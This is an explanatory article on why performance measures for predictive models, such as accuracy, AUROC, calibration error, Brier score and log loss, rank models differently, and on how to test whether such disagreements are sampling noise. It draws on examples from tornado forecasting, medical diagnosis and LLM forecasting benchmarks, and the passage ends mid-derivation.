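# Choosing among predictive models when performance measures rank them differently

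## The measures in question and a case where they disagree

A predictive model uses information about a case to make a forecast, such as the probability that a tumour is malignant or that a borrower will default. To choose between two models, people usually run both on cases with known outcomes and compute a performance measure, a number that summarises how good the forecasts were. There are dozens of these measures, and because they summarise different things, one model often does better than the other on one measure and worse on another. Whoever is choosing must then decide which measure to use, or how to weigh several together.

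Meteorologists faced this problem in 1884. That spring John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether conditions favoured tornadoes in each of 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains. He usually issued these forecasts twice a day. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results into one table.

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
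| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley judged the forecasts by the percentage that came true, which is 96.6% over the whole table. Two months after Finley's paper appeared, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a person who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley made 95 errors, of which 72 were false alarms and 23 were missed tornadoes. The constant forecast makes only 51 errors, all of them missed tornadoes. It scores higher because the percentage of correct forecasts gives false alarms and missed tornadoes equal weight.

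Gilbert and others proposed replacements within months. Gilbert's measure gave credit only for correct tornado forecasts beyond the number expected from random guessing, and Finley scored 0.216 on it. The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted the false alarm rate (72 of 2,752 tornado-free occasions) from the hit rate (28 of 51 tornadoes), which gives 0.523. Peirce reasoned that a forecaster who was infallible 52.3% of the time and guessed at random otherwise would earn the same score. Never forecasting a tornado scores zero on both measures, so Finley scores well above the constant forecast on them despite having a lower percentage correct.

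Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, reanalyzed the table and concluded that Finley's forecasts had real skill, meaning a real association between what Finley forecast and what happened. Stephenson added that skill does not imply value, which depends on what a particular user stands to lose from a false alarm and from a missed tornado. The table does not record those losses.

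### The families of measures

Suppose a model gives each case i, out of N cases, a probability pᵢ of some event. Let yᵢ be 1 if the event happens in case i and 0 if it does not, and let the prevalence π be the proportion of cases in which it happens.

Discrimination is how well a model gives higher scores to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. Take every possible pair of one event case and one non-event case:

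AUROC = (pairs in which the event case has the higher score + ½ × tied pairs) / (all such pairs)

A model with no ability to discriminate has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. The measure depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women whose data were not used to build it. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but a surgeon who believed the new numbers would hardly ever operate aggressively.

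Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives a 30% probability to each of a large group of cases, the event should happen in about 30% of them. One way to put a number on this is to sort the cases into groups with similar predictions and compare, in each group g, the average prediction p̄ with the observed proportion ȳ:

Expected calibration error = Σ (N_g / N) × |p̄_g − ȳ_g|

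The result depends on how the analyst draws the groups and does not show whether the model's predictions are too high or too low, so many statisticians prefer to plot observed proportions against predictions. Despite its high AUROC, ADNEX was miscalibrated in the same 894 women, with 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. A model can also be well calibrated but unable to tell cases apart, as when it gives every case a probability equal to the prevalence.

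Overall probability scores concern how close the predicted probabilities come to what happened, and both discrimination and calibration affect them. The Brier score is the mean squared difference:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Log loss is minus the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

Log loss = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss, but log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If a model gives 90% to an event that doesn't happen, that case adds 0.81 to the sum used to calculate the Brier score and 2.30 to the sum for log loss. At 99% the contributions are 0.98 and 4.61, and at 100% log loss is infinite. Raw Brier scores are hard to interpret because they depend on prevalence. Forecasting the prevalence π for everyone scores π(1 − π), which is 0.16 when the prevalence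 is 20%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, therefore recommend rescaling Brier scores in casual use. At 20% prevalence, a model with a Brier score of 0.10 improves on the 0.16 baseline by 0.06, or 37.5%.

Measures of fit look much the same on paper. Fit is how well a model accounts for observed data, and its basic quantity is the log-likelihood ℓ, which is simply log loss multiplied by −N. Deviance, for yes-or-no outcomes of individual cases, is −2ℓ. McFadden's R-squared compares the model with a null model that predicts the prevalence for everyone:

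R² = 1 − ℓ(model) / ℓ(null)

Fit usually differs from the other measures in the data used to compute it. Analysts often compute it on the same cases they used to estimate the model, and on those cases an extra parameter can never lower the maximised log-likelihood ℓ. Penalised criteria correct for this by adding a penalty that increases with the number of parameters k. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is 2k − 2ℓ and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is k log N − 2ℓ, where N is the number of cases and lower values are better.

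Classification measures need one more ingredient, a decision threshold: the predicted probability at or above which the user acts. Once there is a threshold, every case falls into one of the four cells of Finley's table, as a true positive (TP), false positive (FP), false negative (FN) or true negative (TN). Sensitivity is the proportion of event cases above the threshold, and specificity is the proportion of non-event cases below it. Accuracy is the proportion of all cases on the correct side:

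Accuracy = (TP + TN) / N

Accuracy is the modern name for Finley's measure. The F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), is a popular alternative for rare events and leaves out the true negatives.

Operational-utility measures score a model by the consequences of the decisions that people make with it. They need a statement of what errors cost. Let the cost ratio c be the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative, so that c = 0.1 means a missed event is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Regret is then the average cost of a model's errors compared with perfect decisions:

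Regret = c × FP/N + (1 − c) × FN/N

For a calibrated model, the best decision threshold is c. Acting on a case with probability p has an expected loss of c(1 − p), not acting has an expected loss of (1 − c)p, and the two are equal when p = c. Medical researchers more often use net benefit, which is the number of true positives minus a weighted number of false positives.

Flores and colleagues use regret to explain the problem with Finley's percentage. Accuracy equals 1 − 2 × regret when c is one half. An analyst who picks a model by accuracy therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that both kinds of error are equally bad.

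Many analysts are in that position. Flores and colleagues had a language model read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and record the measures in those that dealt with yes-or-no classifiers. Accuracy appeared in 55.8% of the relevant papers at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and in 61.3% at FAccT, which is about fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, AUROC was the most common measure, at 78.8%. Brier scores and log loss were rare at all three. People checked only a handful of the papers, so the decimals aren't reliable, but the gaps are too wide for that to change the overall pattern.

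### Proper measures

Brier scores and log loss have a property that accuracy lacks. A measure is proper if its expected value is best when the model reports the true probabilities. Suppose the true probability of an event is q and a model reports p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and this is smallest when p = q. Now replace the squared difference with the absolute difference, which looks harmless. The expected score becomes q + p(1 − 2q). If q is 30%, that is 0.3 + 0.4p, and the best report is zero. A forecaster who knows the true risk to be 30% would get a better score by announcing that the event is impossible.

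A strictly proper measure, such as the Brier score or log loss, has its best expected value only when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. With a semi-proper measure, the true probabilities also achieve the best expected value, but some wrong probabilities tie with them. AUROC is semi-proper because changing the predicted probabilities without changing their order doesn't affect it. An improper measure can give wrong probabilities a better expected value than the true ones.

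Van Calster and colleagues ran a simulation to show how badly performance measures can disagree. They generated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people each from a known model, with a prevalence of about 30%, and set the decision threshold at 10%. They compared the true model with ten altered versions. One version divided every true probability below 50% by ten and moved every probability of 50% or more close to 1.

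| | True model | Distorted model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the 10% threshold | 0.408 | 0.737 |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.354 | 0.282 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.177 | 0.232 |
| Net benefit at the 10% threshold | 0.231 | 0.096 |

The distorted model has far better accuracy because it puts everyone with a true risk between 10% and 50% below the threshold. Most of those people will not have the event, so most of these classifications are correct. But a user who acts at 10% implicitly treats a missed event as nine times as bad as a false alarm, while accuracy counts the two errors equally. At a threshold of 50%, where the two errors are equally bad, the distorted model loses its advantage and accuracy becomes semi-proper.

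A proper measure guarantees only that no model has a better expected score than the true one, and in practice the true model is never among the candidates. Two strictly proper measures can rank two wrong models differently, as they did in the same simulation. One altered version overstated everyone's risk, and another made all the predictions too extreme by doubling their log-odds. The overstating version had the worse Brier score (0.200 against 0.190) but the better log loss (0.583 against 0.605). An analyst who discards every improper measure will therefore have fewer conflicts, but some will remain.

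### Which measures to report

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures for models with yes-or-no outcomes on properness and on a requirement they call focus. A measure has focus if it is either purely statistical or properly decision-analytic, with the weight given to each kind of error stated. The area under the precision-recall curve fails this requirement because it ignores true negatives, which amounts to a judgement about which outcomes matter that nobody has to state or defend. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the final version of the work, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* and groups the measures into five domains.

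| Domain | Question | Measures | Meet both criteria | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Do event cases get higher probabilities than non-event cases? | 3 | 1 | AUROC |
| Calibration | Do the probabilities match observed proportions? | 6 | 6 | Calibration plot |
| Overall performance | How close are the probabilities to the outcomes? | 9 | 7 | Plot of the predicted probabilities in each outcome group |
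| Classification | Do cases fall on the correct side of the threshold? | 11 | 0 | None |
| Clinical utility | Do the classifications lead to better decisions? | 3 | 3 | A utility measure such as net benefit, plotted over a range of thresholds |

Seventeen measures meet both criteria, fourteen meet one, and the F1 score meets neither. There is no separate domain for fit. The likelihood and R-squared measures are listed under overall performance, and AIC and BIC are not included. None of the classification measures is proper at the thresholds doctors use, though reporting sensitivity and specificity together as description is acceptable in the preprint's guidance.

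ADNEX itself provides a real example of the problem with that row. Van Calster and colleagues corrected its underestimated probabilities with a simple recalibration. The Brier score improved from 0.133 to 0.118, and net benefit at the 10% threshold barely changed, from 0.443 to 0.444. Accuracy at that threshold fell from 79% to 69%, so a team that selected on accuracy would have kept the version that underestimated the probabilities.

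These recommendations are for judging whether one model is fit for medical use, not for choosing between two, as Van Calster and colleagues acknowledge. They treat the Brier score and related overall measures as optional because they consider separate checks of discrimination and calibration more informative, but they add that overall scores become more interesting when comparing models. Their advice gives no rule for choosing a model when the results conflict. It does establish that discrimination and calibration, however good, are not enough to show that a model should guide decisions, because that also requires weighing the consequences of its errors.

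### Two tests for the same disease

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) gives a small example that includes nearly all of these measures and can be checked by hand. Twenty per cent of patients have a disease. The sensitive test, S, has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%. The specific test, T, has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%. Each test returns only "positive" or "negative", and a doctor who picks one of them treats the patients who test positive. For every 1,000 patients, the results are as follows.

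| | Test S | Test T |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 190 | 100 |
| False negatives | 10 | 100 |
| False positives | 400 | 40 |
| True negatives | 400 | 760 |
| Accuracy | 59% | 86% |
| AUROC | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Brier score | 0.139 | 0.117 |
| Log loss | 0.418 | 0.393 |
| McFadden's R-squared | 0.17 | 0.21 |

The last three rows require a probability of disease for each test result, and the natural choice is the observed frequency of disease among people with that result. For S, this is 32% after a positive result and 2.4% after a negative one. For T, it is 71% and 12%. Assel and colleagues also score the tests as if a positive result meant certain disease and a negative one certain health. The Brier score then equals the error rate, 0.41 for S and 0.14 for T, and ranks the tests in the same order as before.

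On this table, T looks like the obvious choice because it has higher accuracy, better probability scores and a better fit, and it ties with S on AUROC. Test S is less accurate than declaring all 1,000 patients healthy, which would be right 80% of the time. Both tests are perfectly calibrated because their probabilities are the observed frequencies.

Assel and colleagues nonetheless choose S for their example, in which the disease is the spread of a cancer to nearby lymph nodes, the treatment is a relatively benign operation to remove them, and a missed case means the cancer comes back. Using S instead of T prevents 90 missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients and leads to 360 more unnecessary operations. If the operation were dangerous and the disease mild, T would be the better choice, even with the same counts. The choice depends on how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary operation,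 and neither accuracy nor AUROC takes that comparison as an input.

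## Testing whether a disagreement is more than sampling noise

In the comparison of tests S and T, the error rates were treated as known. Usually an analyst has only estimates from a limited set of cases, and another set from the same population would give somewhat different scores. When two models perform similarly, chance can put one ahead on accuracy and the other ahead on calibration. Before looking for the cause of a disagreement, an analyst should check whether sampling noise could explain it.

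Even in a large tournament, a lead can easily be sampling noise. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by 0.26 points per question. Results varied so much between questions that two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. The professionals' lead of 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 was statistically significant.

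### Comparing the models case by case

Suppose models A and B make predictions for the same N cases. For a measure that averages a score over cases, such as the Brier score, let dᵢ be A's score on case i minus B's. The average of these differences, d̄, is the gap between the models, and its 95% interval is

d̄ ± 1.96 × SD(d) / √N

where SD(d) is the standard deviation of the differences. Cases that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other too, and subtracting removes this shared difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the gain in precision as "free", since it takes no extra data.

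If model A is right on 800 of 1,000 cases and model B is right on 780 of the same cases, the separate 95% intervals for their accuracy are 77.5% to 82.5% and 75.4% to 80.6%. These intervals overlap, but whether A's lead is distinguishable from sampling noise depends on how often one model is right where the other is wrong.

| Cases only A gets right | Cases only B gets right | 95% interval for A's lead |
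|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 0.8 to 3.2 points |
| 160 | 140 | −1.4 to 5.4 points |

The separate intervals are the same in both rows, so they can't settle the matter. If hA and hB are the half-widths of the separate intervals and ρ is the correlation between the models' scores across cases, the half-width for the difference is approximately

h = √(hA² + hB² − 2ρ hA hB)

The half-width of the confidence interval for the difference is never more than hA + hB, the sum of the half-widths of the two models' separate intervals, so two intervals that don't overlap do indicate a significant difference. It can be much less than hA + hB, so overlapping intervals don't rule one out. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on household health surveys, warns against assuming that they do.

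AUROC and expected calibration error are not averages of scores for single cases, so the simple formula doesn't apply to them. The paired bootstrap works for these measures as well:

1. Run both models on the same N cases and keep every prediction.
2. Draw N cases at random from that set with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute each measure for both models on the drawn cases and record the difference.
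4. Repeat this a few thousand times. For each measure, the middle 95% of the recorded differences gives an interval for the true difference.

A reversal, in which A leads on one measure and B on another, counts as real only if the intervals for both differences exclude zero. If each interval has an 80% chance of excluding zero and the two tests are independent, both will do so only 64% of the time. When only one does, the analyst can tell which model is better on that measure but not on the other. The models may still differ on the other measure by enough to matter, and its interval gives the range of plausible differences.

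Scoring all models on the same cases also prevents false reversals in their ranking. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a forecasting company, compares rankings by Brier score with rankings by improvement on the market's Brier score. The two rankings were identical in all 25 rounds of ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, because subtracting the market's score shifts every model by the same amount. The rankings can differ only if the models answer different questions.

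When cases come in groups, such as several questions about one election, the analyst should draw whole groups in step 2, because related cases carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Another difficulty arises when results keep arriving and the analyst wants to stop as soon as one model is clearly ahead. Frazier and Poskitt (2025), in *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection*, point out that the usual tests of an average score difference are valid only in large samples. They develop a test that lets the analyst stop or continue as evidence accumulates while still controlling the error rate.

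### Some measures are noisier than others

The number of cases needed to detect a gap between two models rises with the inverse square of the gap. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate in *Foresight Arena* that an AI forecaster whose Brier score is truly 0.02 better than the market's needs about 350 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that advantage. An advantage of 0.01 needs about four times as many.

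One measure may separate the models clearly while another barely separates them on the same cases. Vaticinus Research split the questions in each ForecastBench round into random halves, ranked the models on each half and checked how well the two rankings agreed. The reliability of the Brier ranking was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. For two measures of the information a model adds to the market price, it was 0.22 and 0.09. If either of those measures ranks models differently from the Brier score, the difference is probably mostly noise.

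Sampling noise also inflates expected calibration error. The measure adds up absolute gaps, so chance deviations in different groups of predictions can't cancel out, and even a perfectly calibrated model scores above zero. Such a model would score about 3% on average with 1,000 independent predictions spread evenly over ten groups, and about 6% with 250.

Lightning Rod's *Prediction Market Betting*, published to promote the company's own model, Foresight-32B, compares it with GPT-5 on 251 questions. Foresight-32B had a Brier score of 0.199 against GPT-5's 0.207, and a calibration error of 6.0% against 16.1%. If the differences between the two models vary about as much as in Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's calculation, reliably detecting a Brier gap of 0.008 would take about 2,200 questions. The evidence for a difference in calibration is much stronger, because Foresight-32B's error is about what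 a perfectly calibrated model would show with ten groups, and GPT-5's is far above that.

### Three rankings in Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena is a benchmark that scores language models' forecasts of events traded in a prediction market, where people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A contract's price therefore roughly reflects the traders' estimate of the event's probability. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models the same news and prices and asked for probabilities on 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025. To measure market return, they simulated a $1 bet on whichever side the model considered underpriced. A return of 0.943 means the model got back 94.3 cents per dollar bet.

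The main table reports five of the models, with 95% intervals for two of the three measures.

| Model | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Return (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 ± 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.943 ± 0.042 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 ± 0.005 | 0.043 | 0.864 ± 0.052 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 ± 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.909 ± 0.101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 ± 0.007 | 0.067 | 0.883 ± 0.053 |
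| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 ± 0.008 | 0.060 | 0.805 ± 0.040 |

The five models rank in a different order on each measure. Grok 4 is second on the Brier score, third on calibration and fourth on return. Claude Sonnet 4 is third on the Brier score, first on calibration and second on return.

Yang and colleagues bootstrapped each model separately, so their intervals don't directly test the differences between models. The formula for h still limits what a paired test could find. The Brier score and return rank two pairs of models in opposite orders, and both pairs include Grok 4.

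| Lead | Gap | Half-width if ρ = 1 | Half-width if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 over Claude, Brier score | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Claude over Grok 4, return | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.114 |
| Grok 4 over Gemini, Brier score | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Gemini over Grok 4, return | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.074 |

Claude's lead on return is smaller than the half-width even if the two models' returns are perfectly correlated, so this reversal could easily be noise. Gemini's lead on return would exceed the half-width only if the correlation were above about 0.93. Two models get the same return when they bet on the same side, so a high correlation is possible, but to reach 0.93 they could rarely bet on different sides. Grok 4's leads on the Brier score are more likely to exceed the half-width, because they require correlations of only about 0.14 with Gemini and 0.6 with Claude, and models that read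 the same news and prices probably make many of the same errors.

Even the ranking by Brier score is unstable in small samples. Yang and colleagues drew 100 of the events at random for some experiments. On those events, Grok 4 fell from second to fourth among the five models, 0.020 behind Gemini, and its calibration error rose from 0.043 to 0.117.

Reversals involving calibration are harder to judge because calibration error has no intervals. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude are within 0.002 of each other on it, so their order is weak evidence of a real difference. Llama 4 Scout's calibration error is 0.007 lower than Gemini's, but its Brier score is clearly worse, since the two models' intervals on that score don't overlap.

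Not every reversal is noise, however, and Yang and colleagues prove this with a simple example. An event has a true probability of 0.6 and a contract on it costs $0.50. One forecaster says 0.45 and the other says 0.9. Their expected Brier scores are

0.6 × (0.45 − 1)² + 0.4 × 0.45² = 0.2625

0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.6, and a bet for or against it costs $0.50 and pays $1 if it wins. A forecaster who says 0.45 has a better Brier score on average than one who says 0.9, because 0.45 is closer to 0.6. But 0.45 is below the price, so the first forecaster bets against the event and gets back an average of 0.4 / 0.5 = $0.80 per dollar. The second bets on the event and gets back an average of 0.6 / 0.5 = $1.20, because the return depends on which side of the price the forecast falls.

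Over many such events, the cautious forecaster has the better Brier score whenever fewer than 67.5% of them happen, and the bold one has the better return whenever more than 50% do. As events accumulate, the observed proportion gets closer to 60%, which is between these limits, so the two measures become more certain to rank the forecasters in opposite orders. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 335 independent events for the Brier score and about 190 for the return. Other disagreements also persist with unlimited data.

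The full table of 23 models contains one reversal between the Brier score and return that might be lasting. DeepSeek-R1 has the worst Brier score, 0.303 ± 0.018, while Llama 4 Scout scores 0.219 ± 0.008. A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25. Yet DeepSeek-R1 returned 0.884 ± 0.058 per dollar, against Scout's 0.805 ± 0.040. The return intervals overlap, but the gap of 0.079 is larger than 0.070, the half-width of the interval for the difference if the returns are uncorrelated, so the difference would be significant by the usual standard. However, this is the most convincing reversal among the 253 pairs that 23 models make, and with that many pairs, chance alone could easily produce a result this strong.

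Prophet Arena has continued to add models. Lightning Rod reports that its Foresight V3 later took first place overall, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The company gives only one overall ranking, with no intervals and no scores on the separate measures, so we can't tell from its report whether the three rankings still differ.

### Picking the best of many

Ranking many models requires a stricter standard than comparing two. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. After correcting for the 36 possible comparisons among the nine models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, tested six models on 1,497 questions from a harder version of MMLU and concluded that a sound ranking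 needs both paired comparisons and a correction for the number of comparisons.

The top model's score is also inflated on average, because the model ranks first partly through merit and partly through favourable sampling error. If K equally good models have scores with independent, normally distributed errors and standard error σ, the best score will on average exceed the true value by 0.56σ for K = 2, 1.54σ for K = 10 and 2.51σ for K = 100. For 23 such models with a standard error equal to the median for returns in Prophet Arena, the excess would be about 0.05. Correlation between the errors would reduce it.

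The returns in the full table suggest that luck played a part. The five models with the highest average returns, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and o3, have interval half-widths between 0.093 and 0.124, while the median for all 23 models is 0.052. A few large payouts raise both a model's average return and the width of its interval. The University of Chicago describes one such bet, on a football match that o3-mini gave Toronto FC a 30% chance of winning when the market price implied 11%. Toronto won, and the bet paid nine times the stake. Over 100 bets, one payout of that size adds 0.09 to the average. eWeek's *Can AI Predict the Future?* described o3-mini as the early leader on returns, but it is 12th in the October 2025 table.

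When each measure has a different winner, this inflation exaggerates the conflict. The model with the best Brier score and the model with the best return were each probably helped by luck on the measure they won, so the gap between them is likely to be too large on both measures. The simplest remedy is to choose the finalists on one set of cases and compare them on another.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tested this and other corrections on 100 synthetic benchmarks, each with 173 models and 472 tasks. Splitting the tasks into halves, one for choosing the winner and one for scoring it, left an average error of 0.06 percentage points. But the corrected scores varied more because each used half the data. Their typical error was 1.64 points, against 1.55 for a bootstrap that draws fewer tasks than the benchmark contains. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the inflation is greatest with small samples,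 noisy data and near-ties. When one candidate is far ahead, a correction often makes the estimate less accurate, because it adds noise to a value that was already nearly right.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds the same upward bias when developers tune a single language model on a benchmark and report the score of the best-scoring version.

### Choosing by a measure other than the target

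When the target measure is noisy, an analyst could use a steadier measure to select a model. Log loss, for example, uses more information from each case than accuracy does, because it takes the full predicted probability into account. Rosset reported in 2004 that selecting by AUROC identified the more accurate of two models more often than selecting by accuracy did. Skalak, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana studied selection when the eventual measure is unknown. They found in 2007 that log loss, which they call cross-entropy, was the best measure to select by when the models were well calibrated and there were few cases to select on.

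Huang, Ling and colleagues (2008), in *Proper Model Selection with Significance Test*, objected that these studies ignored the variance of the measures. Rosset had called one model better whenever its average accuracy was higher, however small the difference. Huang and colleagues first repeated Rosset's method on more data, and accuracy was the better selector in 10 of 15 comparisons, with one tie. They then added a paired significance test, so the result could be that either model was better or that there was no significant difference. They counted a selection measure as correct if its result on one part of the data matched the target measure's result on another part.

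When the target was accuracy, selecting models by accuracy was correct 85% of the time, compared with 52% for AUROC and 47% for log loss. Selecting by the target measure also worked best for each of the other measures tested. When the target was an average of five measures, selecting by that average was correct 89% of the time, and log loss was the best single measure at 82%.

This scoring favours the target measure, because it counts AUROC as wrong when it detects a real difference between two models with about the same accuracy. Huang and colleagues examined the problem in one comparison of two decision trees, repeated 100 times. In 65 runs the trees did not differ significantly in accuracy, and the same tree won on AUROC in 21 of those. In the 35 runs with a significant difference, accuracy still identified the better tree more often than AUROC did, 28 times against 17.

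Their experiments don't refute the 2007 finding, because log loss had its advantage in small samples and they selected models on roughly 2,500 to 13,600 cases. Their result for an average of measures supports using log loss when the eventual target measure is unknown. When the target is known and there are plenty of cases, though, the evidence favours selecting on the target. In one of the 15 comparisons, AUROC disagreed with accuracy in all 100 runs, a difference too consistent for a larger sample to correct. With few cases, log loss is a reasonable substitute for the target only if there is reason to think that both favour the same model.

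## Why measures disagree even with unlimited data

More cases reduce sampling noise, but two measures can still rank different models first however many cases there are. The measures may use different information about the forecasts, score them as estimates of different quantities, weight errors differently, or penalize complexity differently. The cause matters because some conflicts disappear once the analyst recalibrates a model or uses it to predict a different quantity, while others leave a choice about which errors matter most.

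### Different information

As the ADNEX example showed, AUROC ignores the size of the predicted probabilities, while calibration measures use it. Suppose a model gives a probability of 10% to 500 cases and 50% to another 500, and both probabilities are right, so 50 events happen in the first group and 250 in the second. The table compares this model with a copy that divides every probability by 100, and with a forecast of 30% for every case.

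| | Original model | Probabilities divided by 100 | 30% for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.500 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.170 | 0.297 | 0.210 |
| Log loss | 0.509 | 1.672 | 0.611 |

Someone choosing between the last two columns would pick the divided model on AUROC and the constant forecast on everything else. To see why, let q(p) be the true frequency of the event among cases that receive probability p. The expected Brier score then splits into two parts:

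Brier score = average of (p − q(p))² + average of q(p)(1 − q(p))

The first part is miscalibration. The second would remain if the model reported q(p) instead of p. The parts are 0.127 and 0.170 for the divided model, and 0 and 0.210 for the constant forecast. Recalibration removes the first part, and the divided model then beats the constant forecast on AUROC, the Brier score and log loss. An analyst who can recalibrate the candidates on separate cases should therefore do so before treating such a conflict as a dilemma.

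Flores and colleagues found a conflict like this in a breast cancer risk dataset. A logistic regression that used breast density had an AUROC of 0.606, against 0.574 for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. But XGBoost had the better log loss, 0.155 against 0.156. They split log loss into its parts and found that XGBoost had much better calibration and slightly worse discrimination. Recalibrating both models would probably put the logistic regression ahead on both measures. However, the gap in log loss is so small that an analyst would need a paired interval before calling this a real reversal.

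### Different targets

Many models forecast a quantity rather than a probability. Suppose demand for a product will be 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. The table scores three forecasts by average absolute error, average squared error, and the cost to a shop that loses $3 for each unit it is short and $1 for each unit left over.

| Forecast | Absolute error | Squared error | Cost to the shop |
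|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 40 | $12.00 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 24 | $9.60 |
| 10 | 6 | 60 | $6.00 |

Each forecast scores best in one column, and all three could come from the same correct understanding of demand. The median is 0, the mean is 4, and 10 is the 75th percentile, which is the best stock level when a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus.

A score is consistent for a quantity, such as the mean, if forecasting that quantity gives the best expected score whatever the distribution of outcomes. Squared error is consistent for the mean μ because the expected squared error of a forecast x is (x − μ)² plus the variance of the outcome, which no forecast can change. Absolute error is consistent for the median. A small increase in the forecast raises the absolute error when the outcome is below the forecast and lowers it by the same amount when the outcome is above, so increasing the forecast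 helps until half the probability is on each side. Absolute error is therefore improper for probabilities. When an event has less than a 50% chance, the median of its 0-or-1 outcome is 0, so a forecast of 0 gives the best expected score even if the event is possible.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how much measures can disagree, using a simulation of a volatile asset. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the data and forecast the true mean for each day. An "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. Their average errors over 100,000 days were as follows.

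| | Statistician | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 5.07 | 22.73 | 7.61 |
| Absolute error | 0.97 | 4.35 | 0.96 |
| Error as a share of the outcome | 258,000 | 1,396,000 | 14,000 |
| Error as a share of the forecast | 0.97 | 0.87 | 19.24 |

The statistician won only on squared error, but could have won on every measure by forecasting a different quantity for each. Reporting the median, which was 0.455 times the mean, would have reduced the absolute error to 0.86. For error as a share of the outcome, the best strategy was to forecast a value close to zero. A forecast of 0.0000000001 every day scored 1.00.

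Gneiting found that 32 of the 41 papers in the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting* compared forecasts by an average error. Squared error appeared in 21 of them, absolute error in 10 and percentage error in 8, with some papers using more than one. Gneiting recommends that whoever asks for a forecast either announce the score in advance or name the quantity they want and use a score consistent with it. If the candidate models output whole probability distributions, the analyst can take the median of each distribution for absolute error and the mean for squared error. If they output single numbers, the analyst has to find out which quantity the developers trained each model to estimate.

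### Different implicit costs

For yes-or-no events, the Brier score, log loss and accuracy all summarise regret, but they differ in the cost ratios they cover.

Take a case with predicted probability p, and suppose that a user with cost ratio c acts whenever p is at least c. If the event does not happen, acting was a mistake that costs c, and every user with a cost ratio up to p makes it. Adding up the cost over those users gives

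∫₀ᵖ c dc = p² / 2

If the event does happen, the users with cost ratios above p fail to act, at a cost of 1 − c each:

∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)² / 2

The case contributes p² to the Brier score if the event does not happen and (1 − p)² if it does, which is twice these amounts. Averaging over all cases gives

Brier score = 2 ∫₀¹ Regret(c) dc

The Brier score is therefore twice the average regret when every cost ratio from 0 to 1 has equal weight. Flores and colleagues trace this result to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill. They state it without the factor of 2, but the proof in their appendix concludes with it. The factor does not affect rankings.

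Log loss comes from the same calculation with a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) on each cost ratio. The weight cancels one factor in each integral, which leaves −log(1 − p) when the event does not happen and −log p when it does. Hence

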